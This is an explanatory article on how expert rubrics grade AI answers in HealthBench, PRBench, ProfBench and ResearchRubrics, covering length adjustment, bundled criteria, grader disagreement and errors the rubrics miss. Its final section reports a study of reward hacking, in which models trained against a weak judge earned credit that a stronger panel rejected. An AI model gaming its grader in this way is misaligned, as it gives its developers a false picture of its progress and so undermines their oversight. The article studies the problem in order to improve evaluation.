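In April 2026, OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which tests models on work that clinicians give to a chatbot, such as advice on a case, medical writing and literature searches. According to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), OpenAI chose the benchmark's 525 conversations from 15,079 that clinicians had held with a model. About half are difficult cases, and in 191 the clinician was trying to provoke a bad answer.

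OpenAI also had physicians answer the same requests. Their answers scored 43.7%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.4 and 59.0% for ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. The physicians had unlimited time and access to the web, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The models met more of the criteria, but that doesn't mean they would treat patients better.

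HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation. If a conversation has two positive criteria of equal weight, its score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Changing one verdict moves that score by 50 percentage points, compared with about nine if there were 11 equal criteria.

Small samples are therefore misleading. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco, of the medical AI company TietAI, tested a new instruction for their system on 50 conversations, the score rose by 3.4 points. On all 525, the same instruction lowered the score by 2.5 points. Even on the full set, they estimate a standard error of about 2.3 points.

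Scores also depend on how a developer passes the conversation to the model. In 115 of the conversations, the clinician follows up on an earlier question, for instance by asking for a table of permitted foods after asking about a diet. Cruz and Rey-Blanco at first gave their system only the last message. When they passed on the whole conversation, the score rose by about six points, which is more than many gains from training.

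OpenAI now recommends the Professional set for comparing leading models because it thinks HealthBench is close to a noise ceiling, the point where the remaining differences mostly reflect imperfect grading. OpenAI's results fit this view. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the HealthBench score went from 57.7% to 57.0%, while the Professional score rose from 46.2% to 60.5%. A flat score could also mean that the newer model was no better at what HealthBench measures. But OpenAI adds that gains on the Professional set predicted gains on its other health tests much better, though outsiders can't check this because those tests are internal.

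According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised the model's published HealthBench results in September because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

### The length-adjusted score

A longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. OpenAI therefore reports a length-adjusted score, which corrects the raw score by a fixed amount for each character above or below a reference length of 2,000. On HealthBench Professional, the correction is 1.47 points per 500 characters:

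Length-adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (average length − 2,000) ÷ 500

A model with a raw score of 60% whose answers average 3,000 characters loses 2.94 points and ends up at 57.1%. If its answers averaged 1,500 characters, it would gain 1.47 points.

In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI derived the rate by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how the score changed with length. The rate is 2.99 points per 500 characters on HealthBench, 3.92 on the Hard subset and 0.20 on Consensus. The rate is probably higher on HealthBench than on the Professional set because extra text can match more criteria when a rubric has 11 of them.

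The adjustment can separate models with almost equal raw scores. The first three rows of this table come from OpenAI's July system card, and the last comes from the August update:

| Benchmark | Model | Raw score | Average length | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5 | 41.6% | 2,880 characters | 34.7% |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.1 | 41.4% | 4,049 characters | 25.4% |
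| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 3,818 characters | 51.8% |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 56.6% | 2,894 characters | 54.0% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were 0.2 points apart before the adjustment and 9.3 points apart after it. In the second pair, the adjustment reversed the order. On the full HealthBench, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score of the eight models in the July card and the lowest adjusted score. A paper that compares its own raw score with OpenAI's adjusted score could therefore report a false gain of several points.

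Unlike AlpacaEval's length control, OpenAI's adjustment uses the same rate for every model, so anyone can calculate it by hand. But the rate describes how OpenAI's models respond to being told to write more, and another company's model may add more or less useful content per character.

The adjustment also assumes that every character has the same effect on the score, which can't be true of very short answers. Applied literally, it would give a model that returned only blank answers nearly 16 points on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.3 Instant had a raw score of 17.8%.

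### Shorter answers in the MDIA study

Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested the effect of deliberately shortening answers. Their system, MDIA, runs each question through several steps on Google's Gemini models. One step gathers evidence, another chooses a specialist prompt, and the last two write and check the answer. In the final version, they instructed the models in the last two steps to keep answers under 3,000 characters by cutting wordiness but never content. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

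With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the length-adjusted score rose from 61.7% to 62.7%. But the smaller length penalty alone added 4.7 points, so the raw score must have fallen by about 3.6 points.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the shorter answers kept their clinical details, because the number of conversations that scored zero fell from 83 to 80. But the raw score also fell, which suggests that the system cut material that met criteria from many answers without increasing the number that scored zero.

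When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same two versions, the score fell from 67.7% to 65.9%. One footnote calls this a rise, but the tables and discussion report a fall. Both judges gave the shorter answers fewer rubric points, but with GPT-5.4 the length adjustment more than made up for the loss. Cruz and Rey-Blanco instead take the fall as a sign that the two judges disagree about the value of length.

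The shorter answers may still be better, since a busy clinician might prefer an answer that omits a few minor points but is 1,600 characters shorter. But nobody asked clinicians to compare the two versions, so the gain of 1.1 points reflects how OpenAI weighs content against length. Cruz and Rey-Blanco suggest checking that weighting with clinicians and leaving references out of the character count, since a list of sources makes an answer longer but also easier to verify.

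To interpret a gain on HealthBench Professional, a reader needs the raw score and the average length as well as the length-adjusted score. Removing 1,000 characters that earned no points raises the adjusted score by 2.9 points. The shorter answer is better for readers, but the higher score doesn't mean that the model's medical knowledge has improved.

### "At least one of" and "all of"

Some criteria in HealthBench Professional contain several requirements. A physician may write a criterion that awards 6 points if an answer mentions "at least one of the following" three items, or only if it mentions "all of the following". Such a criterion gets a single verdict, so an answer receives either all of the points or none.

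Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured how much this affects the scores. They split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge grade the same answers again. For a bundle with three items, the change works like this:

| Original criterion | Items in the answer | Points before the split | Points after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
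| At least one of three, +6 points | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| All of three, +6 points | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| At least one of three, −6 points | 1 | −6 | −2 |

Splitting a criterion that requires "at least one of" several items lowers the score of an answer with only one or two of them, because the original criterion gives full credit for any one. Splitting an "all of" criterion raises the score of an incomplete answer, which would otherwise get no credit. These effects are reversed for penalties. If any one of three listed faults triggers the full deduction, splitting the criterion reduces the deduction for an answer with only one of them.

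These opposite predictions make the experiment convincing, because if the judge had simply become stricter the second time, scores would have fallen for both kinds of split.

As predicted, splitting lowered the average score in conversations with an "at least one of" bundle and raised it in conversations with an "all of" bundle. The drop was about 8 percentage points in two runs and 15.9 in a third, where GPT-5.4 was the judge. The rise was 18.9 points. The changes across the whole benchmark were smaller because most conversations have no bundle. "At least one of" splits lowered the overall score by 3.1 to 6.0 points, and "all of" splits raised it by 2.7.

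Dixit and Hosseini then compared six models under two common judges, with all bundles split. Scores fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one judge and 0.6 to 2.2 under the other. Since every model lost a similar amount, the ranking stayed the same under both judges.

This is reassuring for comparisons between clearly different models, but less so for small gains. Under one judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led GLM-5.3 Flash by 0.9 points before the split and by 0.5 after it. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model, which had answered only 313 of the shared conversations, the same two models were 0.3 points apart under the other judge, and splitting the bundles reversed their order. So when two models are a fraction of a point apart, the wording of a rubric can change which one is ahead.

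The direction of the effect also depends on the benchmark. In MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 conversations about mental health, splitting all bundles raised most models' scores, by up to 1.8 points. Penalties make up 53% of its "at least one of" bundles, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark authors always split bundles. This makes sense for lists of separate requirements, but not for lists of alternatives. If any of three antibiotics would be a good choice, a doctor needs to hear about only one. Splitting the criterion would give an answer that names one antibiotic a third of the points and an answer that lists all three full credit, which encourages padding. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a bundle may be what its author intended, and only clinicians can decide which scoring fits a given case.

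### How often physicians disagree

To check its judge, OpenAI had physicians grade a large set of answers on the 34 broad criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases. Each case is one criterion applied to one answer, and nearly every case had exactly two graders.

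The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked 77% of all criteria as met, so they would often have agreed by chance. Two people who gave random verdicts, each with a 77% probability of "met", would disagree about 35% of the time.

The criterion being graded accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the statistical method, so vague criteria don't seem to explain most of the disagreement. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation in the verdicts themselves. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but they don't differ much in how often physicians disagree about them.

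Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts depends on the particular combination of conversation, answer and criterion. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they are, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders hardly changed the overall rate of disagreement. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and to disagree about those in between.

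Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the uncertainty came from unsettled medical evidence, they disagreed on 13.4%, practically the same as when nothing was uncertain. Missing or ambiguous information more than doubled the odds of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation.

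Borgohain and Mariathas suggest giving the graders more complete scenarios. This would defeat the purpose of some HealthBench conversations, which test whether a model notices that it needs more information and asks for it. Physicians disagreed most often in this category, on 30.0% of cases.

The study has two important gaps. It covers only the 34 broad criteria, and physicians may agree more often on specific ones, such as whether an answer states the time between doses. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently.

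GPT-4.1, the judge, agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time depending on the topic. A better judge couldn't agree with them much more often, because physicians themselves disagree on many cases. Two models that differ only on borderline answers may therefore get different scores even if physicians don't agree on which is better.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

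The rubric in the paracetamol example didn't mention the dose, so the overdose didn't lower the score. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li et al., 2026) tested how common this problem is by planting errors in medical answers and checking whether the scores fell.

They began with answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 HealthBench questions and a list of 13 types of error. The list includes wrong diagnoses, wrong doses, invented studies, missed drug interactions, and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care. For each answer, two models decided which types could apply. Another model then added one error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. It wasn't shown the rubric, so it couldn't aim for or avoid particular criteria. A program and a judge checked the result.

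Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers to judge whether the errors mattered. Two reviewers examined each pair, and in 80.3% of reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most of the disagreement concerned four types of error, such as overconfidence and unnecessary referrals to emergency care, which may do harm without changing the main treatment.

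The judge then graded both answers in each pair on the benchmark's own rubric, one criterion at a time. The most common outcome was a tie, and sometimes the answer with the planted error scored higher. An answer with an error can score higher when the judge is inconsistent or when the error satisfies a criterion. For example, recommending an unnecessary trip to the emergency department might meet a criterion about seeking medical help.

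Farrow and colleagues summarise the outcomes with the paired AUROC. AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. In the paired version, each original answer competes only with its own altered copy:

Paired AUROC = (pairs in which the original scores higher + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means the original always scores higher, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance at identifying the original. If the original wins 30 of 100 pairs, ties 60 and loses 10, the paired AUROC is (30 + 60 ÷ 2) ÷ 100, or 0.60. Twenty wins, 80 ties and no losses would also give 0.60, so the paired AUROC alone doesn't show how often the score stayed the same.

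The paired AUROC was 0.599 on HealthBench. It was close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, probably in part because a rubric with two criteria can cover very few of the facts in an answer. When Farrow and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 regrade more than 2,000 of the HealthBench pairs, ties were still the most common outcome. A stronger judge doesn't help much if no criterion in the rubric covers the fact that changed.

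Results on HealthBench varied by type of error. The original answer won most of its pairs for only three of the 13 types, and for six the result was indistinguishable from chance. Rubrics often covered wrong treatments and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care, because a physician writing criteria can anticipate these mistakes. They rarely covered wrong doses, wrong thresholds (such as a blood pressure target) or unsupported additions to an otherwise good answer. This is worrying because the clinical reviewers agreed that wrong doses and thresholds could change a patient's treatment.

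Criteria written for one question worked better than criteria shared across questions, with paired AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.54 respectively. A separate experiment by Farrow and colleagues, using 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers, shows why. In their rubrics, 79% of the criteria concerned specific facts. When they removed those criteria, ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%, and the paired AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

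Dixit and Hosseini found further signs of poor coverage in HealthBench Professional. They used five language models to look for faults in its rubrics. In 89% of the conversations, a majority of the models flagged a missing criterion for something the prompt implied. No physician checked these judgments, and the models often disagreed about which rubrics were at fault, so the exact figure isn't reliable.

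So OpenAI's preferred benchmark is the one whose scores changed least in response to planted errors. The two findings are compatible because a stronger model may meet more of the physicians' criteria, and the Professional set can measure that even if it misses most individual mistakes. But if training makes answers more complete and also introduces a few wrong doses, the score can rise while the answers become more dangerous.

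The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. The errors were artificial, and a strong model may rarely make them. Nobody verified the original answers, so some probably contained errors before the team added another.

### Checking facts separately

One remedy is to add a criterion for each type of error. When Farrow and colleagues did this, the judge detected 91% of the invented studies, 86% of the unnecessary emergency referrals and 62% of the wrong treatments. However, these criteria described errors that the team had planted, and benchmark authors can't write criteria for mistakes they haven't thought of. The judge also labeled many real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended.

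Farrow and colleagues also tried retrieval, which doesn't require a list of likely errors. A model broke each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each one and marked the claims that the evidence didn't support. They tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs that had tied on the rubric. The model extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and marked it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it found about 78% of the errors overall. It did particularly well on wrong doses and invented evidence, where rubrics did badly.

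But it also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these may have been real errors by o3, and others may have been correct claims for which the search found poor evidence, but telling them apart requires expert review. A flag on more than half of the unaltered answers isn't much use for deciding which answers are safe. Retrieval also can't detect omissions, such as a missing warning, because there is no claim to look up, and the team left omissions out of this test. A curated collection of medical sources might reduce the false alarms, but the team found that approach too expensive to try.

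A factual error rate reported next to the rubric score is still useful for comparing models, even if the checker makes mistakes. For its August update, which reported both, OpenAI used a judge with web access to check for factual errors in answers to several sets of prompts, including one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and its length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional was 15.6 points higher. The prompts differ from HealthBench's, and false alarms may affect the two models differently. But the lower error rate makes it less likely that the 15.6-point gain came from more complete answers with more mistakes, which the rubric score alone couldn't rule out.

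## PRBench, ProfBench and ResearchRubrics: professional answers and reports

Three benchmarks from late 2025 use expert rubrics to grade work that a lawyer, banker, scientist or consultant might hand to a client or a manager. PRBench, which covers law and finance, is the closest to HealthBench. The data company Scale AI collected 500 law tasks and 600 finance tasks for it from 182 professionals (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025, *PRBench*). The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. They wrote questions that they or their clients would ask. About 30% of the tasks are conversations with several turns.

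In one law task, a police officer in New Hampshire searched a man's house without a warrant. The man filmed the officer and now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. His lawyer wants to know the best defence before trial. In one finance task, a bank asks which early signs would show that it was running short of liquid assets (cash and anything it can quickly turn into cash), and what it should do when they appear.

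Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, with 19,356 in total. Each criterion carries from −10 to +10 points. To keep the weights consistent, the writers first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. The judge is OpenAI's o4-mini, and each task's score is calculated as in HealthBench.

The criteria fall into 11 categories. This table paraphrases one criterion for most of them, from the wiretapping and bank tasks:

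| Category | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Legal accuracy | Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, the main federal appeals ruling for that region | +10 |
| Application of law to facts | Infers that people can often see and overhear what happens in a driveway | +7 |
| Procedural correctness | Argues for dismissal if the indictment doesn't allege a knowing state of mind | +9 |
| Financial accuracy | Gives the correct formula for the liquidity ratio | +10 |
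| Process transparency | Says whether each step adds liquid assets or reduces outflows | +7 |
| Handling uncertainty | States at least five of seven listed assumptions | +7 |
| Practical utility | Gives at least three warning signs with numbers | +10 |
| Risk disclosure | Mentions at least two payment deadlines | +6 |
| Instruction following | Defines one point of failure and uses it throughout | +10 |

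The wiretapping rubric also deducts points for mentioning a case called *State v. Gerring*.

The instructions for writers prohibited bundled and repeated criteria, but the printed samples contain both. The "at least five of seven" criterion is a bundle like those in HealthBench Professional. In the wiretapping rubric, four criteria reward versions of the same argument, that the officer couldn't reasonably expect privacy, so an answer that misses it loses points four times.

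### What a professional answer needs

A chatbot could tell the lawyer that the court should dismiss the charge because people generally have a right to film the police in public. That reply would be correct and might satisfy a curious reader, but it would earn only a small share of the points.

A professional answer has to cover points that the user didn't ask about. The lawyer didn't ask what the prosecution must prove about the client's state of mind, but the case could end if the prosecution can't prove it. Longer answers therefore have an advantage, as they do on HealthBench.

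The answer also has to state its assumptions, though in a casual chat a sensible guess would often be enough. The bank's plan depends on how much it can borrow and in which currencies, and the question gives neither. If the answer states what it assumes, the bank can put in its own figures.

The rubrics reward case names, formulas and intermediate steps so that another professional can check the work. Web search doesn't always improve the answers. It raised the score of OpenAI's o3 from 35.2% to 39.8% on the hardest law tasks, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 26.6% to 20.7% on the hardest finance tasks. Akyürek and colleagues found that models whose scores fell relied too much on outside material and didn't give a coherent answer.

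Finally, the reader needs a conclusion they can act on. The bank's rubric rewards an answer that gives each step a time frame and a responsible team. The lawyer's rubric gives 8 points for predicting that the charge will probably fail.

The models of 2025 were better at following instructions and giving practical advice than at showing their work or getting the law and the figures right. Some categories contain only penalties for a particular task, so Akyürek and colleagues used a different formula to compare categories. It measures where an answer's total falls between the worst and best possible totals. The paracetamol answer in the HealthBench example, with 9 points on a scale from −9 to 25, scored 36% with the usual formula but would score 53% with this one. PRBench's category scores and overall scores are therefore on different scales.

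### PRBench scores

In the original paper, the best scores were 51% in finance and 50% in law. On the hard subsets, they were 39% and 37%. These subsets contain the half of the tasks on which the 20 tested models had the lowest average scores, so low results partly reflect how the tasks were selected. The same model may therefore score 51% in a paper that uses all the finance tasks and 39% in one that uses only the hard subset.

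According to Scale AI, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest score on the full set of law tasks by early December 2026, at 61.2%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 58.8% and Gemini 4 Neon at 57.7%. Several newer models scored lower than their predecessors. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1%, compared with 49.0% for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored 49.0%, almost ten points below Fable 5.1, though it was run at a lower reasoning setting.

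It seems unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra knows less law than GPT-5. It may write shorter answers that cover fewer of the listed points, or leave out explanations that a lawyer wouldn't need. The leaderboard doesn't report answer lengths or correct for them, so readers can't tell from the scores whether the model gives worse advice or just shorter answers.

### ProfBench's reports

ProfBench tests longer assignments, like those a manager might give a junior colleague. It has 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) report that 38 experts, who weren't allowed to use language models, took between 10 and 20 hours to create each task. Most of the experts had a PhD, an MBA or a related degree with work experience.

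A finance task asks for an investment memo on how an international vaccine fund raised money on capital markets and whether other causes could do the same. A chemistry task asks for the volumes, concentrations and acidity at several stages of a titration. Models also receive an average of about 25 pages of reference documents per task.

Each task has 15 to 59 criteria. About 63% concern reasoning, such as calculating a processing fee correctly. Another 34% concern extraction, meaning that the report includes the right facts. The other 3% concern style, such as a word limit. The experts also graded answers from three models (o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1) on every criterion, producing 7,347 response-criterion pairs, each with a yes-or-no verdict. Each criterion appears in three pairs, so the benchmark has about 2,450 criteria.

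Each criterion is worth 1 to 4 points, with 1 for an additional detail and 4 for something critical. A report's score is the share of the available points it earns, and no criterion subtracts points. GPT-5 had the best score at release, 65.9%. It did best in consulting (80.0%) and worst in physics (49.3%).

Without the reference documents, o3's *ProfBench* score fell from 61.4% to 52.0%, and web search raised it only to 56.1%. NVIDIA's leaderboard for reports written with the documents dates from September 2025, and GPT-5 still leads it with 65.9%. On a second leaderboard, which NVIDIA updated in June 2026, models receive only the prompt, so their scores can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 65.9% to tell whether a model has overtaken it.

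Length affects scores less than it does on HealthBench. When Wang and colleagues set GPT-5 to low verbosity, its reports shrank from 5,388 to 3,732 characters and its score fell by 3.0 points. That is about 0.9 points per 500 characters, compared with OpenAI's rate of 1.47 for HealthBench Professional. High verbosity added about 1,700 characters but only 1.1 points, so extra text seems to add less to the score once a report covers the main points.

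### How the ProfBench team chose a judge

A judge that favours answers from its own model family would distort the ranking. Because experts had graded the same answers, Wang and colleagues could measure this directly. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then calculated the judge's bias for each of the three models:

Bias = average of (judge's verdict − expert's verdict) over all criteria

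If experts mark 50 of 100 criteria as met and the judge marks 55, the bias is +5 percentage points. A judge that is equally generous to every model doesn't change the ranking, so what matters is the difference between models:

Bias index = highest of the three biases − lowest of the three biases

The team subtracted this index from the judge's Macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. They also compared the cost of grading.

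| Judge | Bias for o3 | Bias for R1 | Bias for Grok 4 | Bias index | Macro-F1 | Overall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 | 76.3 | 75.4 | $11.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 | 67.9 | 54.1 | $0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 | 75.2 | 70.2 | $20.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 | 79.2 | 78.2 | $41.46 |
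| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 77.3 | 76.7 | $0.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | +1.6 | −1.4 | +0.3 | 3.0 | 78.4 | 75.4 | $0.88 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mixed | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 78.7 | 78.2 | $0.70 |

The team chose gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the judge. With high reasoning effort it was more accurate on physics, chemistry and style criteria, but it also scored o3, another OpenAI model, more generously. The team therefore used high effort for those criteria and low effort for the rest. This mixed judge did as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Pro at less than 2% of the cost.

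The bias index measures how unequally a judge treats three particular models, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the judge favours its own family. GPT-4.1 nano has the highest index in the table because it was much too harsh on o3, also an OpenAI model. Claude Sonnet 4 has an index of 5.0, although none of the answers came from a Claude model. A low index doesn't rule out bias for or against any other model.

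The mixed judge's figures may also make it look slightly better than it is, because the team chose its settings using the same verdicts they used to test it. In weighted scores, experts put o3 ahead of Grok 4 by 0.9 points (52.7% to 51.8%), while the judge put it ahead by 3.0 (53.5% to 50.5%). This two-point error is less than half of GPT-5's 4.5-point lead over o3, but it is as large as many gains from post-training.

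### Mandatory criteria and partial credit in ResearchRubrics

The longest answers come from deep research agents, systems that search the web many times and then write a report. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria. The prompts range from business plans and history to consumer questions. Reports from Google's Gemini agent averaged about 7,500 words, and Perplexity's about 1,800.

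Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 and 5, positive or negative, mark mandatory criteria. A report that misses a positive one is inadequate, and a report that meets a negative one contains a severe error. The other criteria are optional and separate a strong report from an adequate one. In 45% to 50% of their failures, the agents either missed a requirement that the prompt didn't state or failed to combine information from several sources. For example, a reader might expect a report on a medical treatment to cover side effects even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

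The distinction between mandatory and optional criteria affects the score only through their weights. A report can fail a mandatory criterion and make up the points with optional ones, so a score of 60% could mean an unusable report or a sound one without much polish. Sharma and colleagues point this out and report failures separately for the two types, since the total alone doesn't show the difference.

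ResearchRubrics also allows partial credit. In three-level grading, the judge marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0), and multiplies this value by the weight. Two-level grading treats "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Suppose that a bakery asks for a report on whether to replace its delivery van with an electric one:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points, three levels | Points, two levels |
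|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to replace the van | +5 (mandatory) | satisfied | 5 | 5 |
| Compares purchase, energy and repair costs over five years | +5 (mandatory) | partial: omits repairs | 2.5 | 0 |
| Gives a source for every price | +4 (mandatory) | partial: some prices only | 2 | 0 |
| States the assumed yearly mileage | +3 (optional) | satisfied | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions available grants | +3 (optional) | not satisfied | 0 | 0 |
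| Spends space on irrelevant history | −2 (optional) | partial: one paragraph | −1 | 0 |
| Total out of 20 | | | 11.5 (57.5%) | 8 (40%) |

The same report scores 17.5 points lower with two grading levels. The score on an individual criterion can still rise, because a partially met penalty no longer counts.

The number of grading levels also affects the size of a gain. If the bakery's report is revised to add the repair costs and the missing sources, its three-level score rises 22.5 points to 80%, while its two-level score rises 45 points to 85%. A revision that only turns absent points into half-finished ones raises the three-level score but not the two-level score.

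With real reports, the difference was smaller:

| Agent | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

These results date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents. They do show that the choice of grading method changed each score by six to eight points without changing the order.

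Sharma and colleagues favour two grading levels because the judges then agreed better with people. Macro-F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of this drop is inevitable, since matching one of three labels is harder than matching one of two, and macro-F1 treats a near miss as a complete error. But two-level grading also separated the agents slightly more clearly, so partial credit helped little here. It might be more useful in training, where a half-finished answer should perhaps score higher than an empty one.

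### Whose idea of a good report?

A rubric begins as one expert's opinion of what a report should contain. The wiretapping rubric, for instance, lists mentioning pretrial motions, such as a motion to suppress evidence, as critically detrimental. Since the officer had no warrant, another defence lawyer might well consider a brief mention harmless or even useful.

All three teams had other people review the criteria. In PRBench, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, which suggests that they reviewed them critically. Three people handled each ResearchRubrics task, but its "experts" are people with strong backgrounds in science or technology who are good at designing tasks, not necessarily specialists in the subject.

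Experts also agree fairly well on whether an answer meets a criterion. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On PRBench, kappa between two experts was 0.589, and they gave the same verdict about 80% of the time, a rate similar to that of the physicians on HealthBench. The judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.603. On ProfBench, kappa was 0.912 over 1,127 pairs. Agreement is probably higher there because many of the criteria contain an exact fact or number, such as an acidity of 9.05 give or take 0.05, whereas a lawyer on PRBench has to decide whether a paragraph amounts to an argument.

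This evidence answers only part of the objection. It shows that other experts find the criteria reasonable and mostly read them the same way, but not that they would have chosen the same criteria or weights. A reviewer can accept a criterion they would never have written, and is less likely to notice a missing one. A better test would be to have two experts independently write rubrics for the same prompt, grade the same answers with each rubric, and see whether the same model wins.

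One expert's peculiar preference matters less when comparing two models, because it applies to both and affects only a few tasks. It also matters less in PRBench, which averages over 182 experts, than in ProfBench, which averages over 38. But averaging doesn't remove preferences that the experts share. PRBench's writers were told to cover every aspect of a perfect response, which favours thorough answers over selective ones across the whole benchmark, though a busy client might prefer a selective one.

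## What happened when models were trained on rubric scores

A rubric that favours thorough answers matters more when developers train a model on its scores, because the model learns to write such answers. In 2025, Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* described training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way. The method works like the training on program checks in the IFBench study, except that a judge grades each answer against the prompt's rubric. In the simplest version, the reward is the usual rubric score, the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10. The trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on grades given without a rubric. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in this test. If the model had learned to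 write answers that GPT-4o-mini grades too generously, the test would have counted that as improvement.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

In May 2026, another Scale AI team used different judges for training and testing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models.

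For each subject, the team trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers on the same criteria. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

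To see how much of the apparent progress was real, the team calculated an exploitation rate every 25 training steps. A criterion was newly credited if the training judge marked it as met but hadn't 25 steps earlier.

Exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it, so the estimate is conservative.

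Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When the team repeated the medical run under the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate rose by about as much.

Some of the initial 39% is ordinary grading error, since GPT-4o-mini also gave undeserved credit to the untrained model. The later rise could also have happened without the model finding new ways to fool the judge. A model's answers vary between checkpoints, so some criteria gain credit, lose it and gain it again. When real progress slows, these borderline cases make up a larger share of the new credits, which can raise the rate.

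The scores themselves are clearer evidence. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9%, then slipped to 36.0%. HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded on 1,000 prompts, followed a similar pattern:

| Training step | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
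| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Training with even the weak judge produced a gain of six points. But a developer who watched only the training judge's score would have kept training after the model stopped improving.

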